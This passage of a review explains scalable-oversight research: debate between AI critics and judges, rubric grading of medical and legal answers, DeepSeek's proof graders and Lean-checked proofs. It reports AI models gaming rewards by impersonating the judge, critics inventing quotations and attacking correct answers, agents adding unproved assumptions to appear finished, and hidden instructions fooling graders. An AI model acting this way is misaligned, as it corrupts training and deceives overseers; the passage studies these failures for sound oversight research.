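For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it accepts. The score for right answers uses the same definitions, with right and wrong swapped and acceptance in place of rejection. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

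Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for right answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only ten points higher, at 80 per cent, but its macro-F1 is 0.73.

The table shows how often each model could solve the tasks alone and how many points debate added to macro-F1 (scored from 0 to 100) compared with consultancy.

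| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
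| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that it rejected hardly changed. The drop matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

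An unopposed argument tended to make judges more willing to accept any answer. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that would break the program or an example grid that contradicted the proposed rule. For Opus 4.5, though, much of the benefit came from becoming more willing to accept answers. When it saw only the answer, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of right answers by 33.3 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5.

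### When a critic is useful

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did not help in the gpt-oss pair, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge, or in the pair with Qwen3-4B, where the two were about equal.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves in 78 to 100 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop. Both tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

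Whether debate worked depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. It was not enough for checking to be easier than solving. All the strong models were better at marking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and this statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding a second consultant, who defended a separate answer, did not significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse. For labelling, a single independent critique would therefore be about as good as a debate, and cheaper.

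The size of the gain depended partly on how badly the judge did without a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the debate score stayed at about 83, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The original prompt had also worsened the smaller judge's performance by pressing it to be sceptical of the proposer, so Elasky and colleagues consider the 7.3-point gain with a simpler prompt more reliable for that pair. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the two largest gains may also be too high.

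In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of their critics. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly as labels. Developers need the judge in case the critic is dishonest, but these critics had no particular incentive to mislead.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that the puzzles were much harder than the coding problems, so other differences in ability might explain the pattern. They tested only labelling, not training, and a program could check every answer. They hope critics could also point out hidden assumptions in research proposals or confusions in an experiment's design, but have not tested this.

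Earlier trials show how much these experiments depend on an accurate answer key. On BigCodeBench, a widely used programming test, the judge accepted 90 per cent of supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced this largely to faults in the test. One problem used a range of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the answer key listed nine. Both debaters gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for agreeing with them. An automated review found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

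### Training a model to win debates

A critic may behave differently once training rewards it for winning. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the RLAIF version, the judge read each solution and rewarded the model for final answers it deemed correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

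With RLAIF, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90 per cent of the time when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost always by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for RLAIF and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which was more useful than the higher peak itself because, on a task without an answer key, developers could not tell when an RLAIF model had started to get worse.

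This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a model trained by debate will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

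The critic learned to attack correct solutions, even when its instructions told it to confirm them, because attacking earned the reward. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky's experiment, where nobody had trained the critics to win.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Knowing that a solution is wrong and convincing a weaker judge of it seem to be different skills. Maths is also a favourable case, because judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when a question has no clear correct answer.

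### People and AI judges respond differently

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared how humans and weaker AI models judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on scientific and technical topics. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

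Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3 per cent before it and 48.8 per cent after. When several people watched a debate and voted, with confident votes counting more, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could have been due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they had less to gain than the people did. Even so, the results suggest that an experiment with AI judges can underestimate how much debate helps people. They are also a warning to developers who plan to use only AI judges, because debate can make an AI judge less accurate.

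### As the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight will work against much stronger systems. They gave models Elo scores for general ability and for skill at overseeing or evading oversight in four games. On an ordinary Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are safer, but the chain needs more of them, and each adds a chance of failure. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, all five will succeed only 59 per cent of the time. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0 per cent for finding backdoors in code and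 9.4 per cent for a war game. All four rates fell further with stronger systems.

Debate did best of the four, but its estimated failure rate of nearly half is too high for it to be a sufficient safeguard. This estimate is compatible with Elasky's finding that debate added most when the critic was much more capable than the judge. As that gap widens, debate can become both more useful relative to consultancy and less reliable overall.

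Theorists have asked what debate could achieve with ideal debaters. The judge might need to do only modest work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many parts of the debate a judge has to inspect. When the answer depends on all n pieces of the input, that number is at least on the order of log n. For a million pieces, the base-2 logarithm is only about 20.

The guarantee that the right side will win covers only some problems. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the best existing protocol works for problems that break down into parts stably, which roughly means that small errors in judging the parts do not overturn the final answer. The paper improves on that protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no method that treats the problem as a black box can do better. Many practical questions may not break down so neatly.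 *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and so influence what else the judge believes.

### Use by AI companies

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using such oversight protocols in production. They made this claim in one sentence of their review of earlier work and did not base it on a survey, and companies publish little about how they train their models. The trials of CriticGPT on ChatGPT's training data and of weak-to-strong training on Claude Sonnet 4 came close to production, but both were experiments.

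Anthropic's use of RLAIF would be an exception under Huang and colleagues' broader definition of scalable oversight. But Bodkin and colleagues seem to mean methods such as debate, since their example of progress in the field is Kenton's 2024 study of weak judges and strong debaters.

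## Expert rubrics and machine-checked proofs

In debate and weak-to-strong training, the supervisor has to work out for itself whether an answer is right. Developers can make this easier by fixing the standard of correctness in advance. Anthropic's written principles set a loose standard for harmlessness, and reference answers set a precise one for the finance questions. Experts can also list what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge then marks each item. For mathematical proofs, a program can check every step, so the developer needs no judge.

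### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of grading criteria, each worth some number of points. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of the test for Japan and explain how the scoring works. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

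score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Some criteria describe errors or dangers and carry negative points. HealthBench uses the score to compare models, but a developer can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose someone writes that they have felt pressure in their chest for twenty minutes. A simple rubric might treat three answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
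|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Says not to drive to hospital | 4 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Explains why in plain words | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Says that pain which comes and goes is harmless | −8 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 12/16 = 0.75 | −6/16 = −0.375 | 16/16 = 1 |

Training on these scores would make answers like C more likely and answers like B less likely. But if C also suggested taking a relative's heart tablets, it would still get full marks, because no criterion covers this. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports such blind spots in medical rubrics, based on experiments in which one model inserted errors into another's answers. A developer could add a criterion such as "contains no dangerous advice", but the judge would then need the medical knowledge that the rubric was meant to supply.

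Because of the weights, some of the judge's mistakes change the reward much more than others. A wrong verdict on the ambulance criterion changes it by 0.625, compared with 0.125 for a wrong verdict on plain wording.

Good rubrics take a lot of expert time. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a Chinese legal test that needed about three expert hours for each task and its rubric. But the same rubric can be used to grade every answer a model writes to that task. If the model writes 1,000 answers during training, three hours comes to about 11 seconds of expert time per answer. This makes better use of limited expert attention, as Amodei and colleagues wanted in 2016.

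### Agreement with physicians

According to Nagl, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians on HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria was within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. Physicians often disagree, though. In the Japanese project, two physicians independently marked a model's answers against the rubrics and gave the same verdict on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51). The cases differed from those in the GPT-4.1 comparison, but the result suggests that matching a physician is a modest standard.

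*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, compared its AI judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions each. The judge's macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 0.844 against a group of mostly residents and 0.808 against a group of mostly more senior doctors.

A judge can also correctly apply a criterion that is wrong for the patient. Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with a machine translation of HealthBench's rubrics and with a version adapted to Japanese medicine. The adapted version, for example, replaced a foreign ambulance number with Japan's 119 and American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. On the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7 per cent of the verdicts changed, compared with 7.3 per cent when the researchers simply repeated the grading. The models' overall ranking stayed roughly the same, so a developer looking only at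 the ranking could easily have missed the problem. In training, the unadapted criteria would have rewarded some advice that is wrong in Japan.

A model drafted most of the Japanese changes. Specialists adopted its proposal for 80.7 per cent of the criteria and rewrote 4.4 per cent from scratch. But physicians had already decided what the original criteria should test and how many points each was worth. Model-generated rubrics have been worse than expert ones in the comparisons Nagl reviewed.

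### What rubrics improve in legal grading

Legal answers are harder to grade because two lawyers can reach different conclusions and both deserve good marks. Nagl found that a task-specific rubric improved AI judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else. In one study of German exams, giving a judge a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with the graders from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law. These figures use a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. However, the public-law exam had only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered the agreement of a newer model, GPT-5.1.

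On four American law-school finals, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it used a simple prompt.

Rubrics did worse than pairwise comparisons in a study that asked practising lawyers to grade answers written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments correlated at 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, and at 0.15 when they used a rubric. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, at 0.38 against 0.20. An ordinary preference label may therefore capture something about quality that a checklist misses. Nagl points out that the researchers created the three levels by prompting a model, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers more often differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric is better suited to record.

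Adding up points can also penalise a good answer that takes an unexpected route. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate argues convincingly that the answer is no and stops. Marking the candidate out of ten gives 40 per cent for a defensible solution, while marking out of four gives full marks for less work. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two routes. Nagl found no study testing whether an automatic grader of legal answers handles such cases correctly.

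An AI judge may also miss an error serious enough to outweigh everything an answer gets right. On the Polish public-procurement exam, an AI judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

The most serious problem for training is manipulation. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer fooled rubric-based graders in 56.9 per cent of attacks on average. Reinforcement learning can entrench such tricks because it strengthens whatever earns a high reward. In Kenton's experiment, the model learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge, although no one had taught it to. Nagl's own earlier work found a milder version of the problem, in which prompts tuned to score well with a strict judge became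 too closely fitted to that judge's habits.

### Training a grader for proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a much more general rubric to train a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many proofs do not end in a number.

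The DeepSeek rubric gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of them.

The researchers used these scores to train a proof grader, which lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives a score. Provided its report is in the right format, its reward is:

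reward = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

If the expert gives a proof 0 and the grader gives it 0.5, the grader's reward is 0.5.

The grader can exploit this formula because it can match the expert's score without giving true reasons. When a proof deserves 0, the grader earns the full reward for scoring it 0, even if every flaw it lists is imaginary.

To fix this, experts also scored the grader's written criticisms, and the researchers used those scores to train a second grader to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the first grader's score. The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark, so a correct score supported by invented flaws could earn 1 × 0 = 0.

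The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from criticisms that scored higher with the second grader without being more accurate.

The proof grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. When this model assessed its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The researchers therefore added the self-assessment to the reward, with a weight of 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the proof itself.

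A model that writes a fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if it admits and accurately describes the flaw, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its mistakes, but it still gets some credit for admitting those it cannot repair. These incentives depend on the graders noticing the mistakes.

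### Replacing the experts' labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler, and the grader needed new training labels for them. Marking these proofs took experts longer and longer. The researchers first gave the experts several of the grader's reports to check, which was quicker than searching for flaws from scratch. They then automated the checking as well:

1. The grader examines the same proof many times, independently.

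2. Whenever it reports a flaw, the second grader checks the report several times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.

3. If enough valid reports support the lowest score that the grader gave, that score becomes the label. If no report of a flaw is valid, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

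Repeated checks help when the grader detects a flaw only some of the time. If each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw and the checks are independent, eight checks will all miss it about 17 per cent of the time, while 64 will all miss it less than once in a million. But if the grader cannot detect the flaw, all 64 checks will miss it and the proof will get a label of 1. The second grader does not help in this case, because it checks only the flaws that the first one reports.

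Shao and colleagues say quality checks confirmed that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but not how many proofs the experts checked or how often they agreed with the labels. The most useful figure would be the share of proofs labelled 1 in which an expert found a fatal flaw, since those wrong labels would teach the grader to accept bad arguments.

The contest results are better evidence, because experts marked the final proofs. For each problem, the model improved a large set of attempts over up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

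The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model had usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. The graders had evidently learned much about what makes a proof sound, though 24 problems are too few to show whether they miss rare kinds of error. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own proof grader marked the answers.

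Experts could still judge all the contest proofs, given enough time. The experiment therefore supports the label-volume claim in a case where human labels are expensive. The AI labels depended on expert ones, since both graders had learned from experts before labeling proofs on their own.

### Proofs that a program checks

Unlike a proof in ordinary language, a formal proof can be checked without a reader who understands it, because it spells out every step in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from what came before.

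The kernel can check a proof without understanding the theorem or being able to find a proof itself. AI judges tend to become less reliable as the model they judge becomes more capable than they are, but the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, including ones that no human could have found.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean on the classification of finite simple groups, probably the longest proof ever written by people. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

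In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese newspaper article about an earlier project, 韩 (2026) writes that it is almost impossible for people to check all of a huge mathematical proof. Just one part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to put into a form that a computer could check.

Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce a complete formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

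The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the literature were more notable. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), describes the most serious one. In 1986 the mathematician John Walter assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always led back to the same family. The agents found a counterexample. The theorem Walter was proving is still true, but Axiom had to prove it another way.

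This is reliable supervision of work too long for any person to judge. People could know the steps were valid without reading the 43.1 million lines or trusting the agents that wrote them. But the supervision did not come from AI feedback, since no model's opinion decided whether the proof was correct and no rater had to choose between two proofs.

### What Lean leaves to people

The kernel establishes that a proof supports the theorem as the code states it. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they meant. A blog post about Lean, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a short example:

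for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, both sides equal zero, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although no valid proof of it could exist.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, which can't be proved, because an agent can prove the weak statement and appear to have finished. This happened early in the Axiom project, when agents repeatedly added assumptions that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the reasoning because it was valid under those assumptions. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries after assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that depended on the assumptions.

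A reviewer can have Lean list the axioms behind a finished theorem and look for "sorry", which marks a missing proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no missing proofs. The reviewer also has to run the code. The reviewer who wrote the Xena post ran out of memory on Claude's 13 million lines and had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic.

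Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, but the classification theorem depends on the definitions of all the groups in its list. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter. Because Lean checks the proof, a specialist would need to read only those lines, which at a minute a line would take about 93 hours, or a few weeks of work. Reading all 43.1 million lines at that rate would take around 400 working years.

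That work may not have been done yet. In November 2026 the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which came from a library of AI-generated code. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right was that Axiom's proof succeeded. If a bad definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would have been false and no proof could have passed. The proof's success does not rule out a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow, which would only have made the theorem easier to prove.

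Sometimes the code proves less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, not its main result. OpenAI has also retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error of the kind the kernel would have caught.

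### Tasks with no such checker

Developers can also use a proof checker's verdict as a reward during training. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) group this reward with others that come from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or playing a game. They warn that the less a reward depends on such independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit.

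Their examples of tasks without an automatic check include creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work by AI agents. Such tasks may have several good outcomes, and the best one can depend on the circumstances or on consequences that appear much later. Before a program can check an answer, someone has to write down exactly what counts as success. Nobody knows how to do this for good advice to a person with chest pain, a fair legal judgment or a safe plan for developing AI.

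Software falls in between. Tests check only the cases someone thought to include, and the programming model in Wen's experiment learned to pass simple tests with code that failed harder ones. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties the programmer specified. A program proven to send each payment exactly once might still send it to the wrong person if the specification didn't define who should receive it.

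In principle, Lean could also check DeepSeek's ordinary-language proofs if someone translated them, and the result would show whether the AI graders had been right. Legal opinions and medical answers can't be translated into Lean, so developers can test an AI judge's verdict on them only against expert judgment or what later happens to the client or patient.
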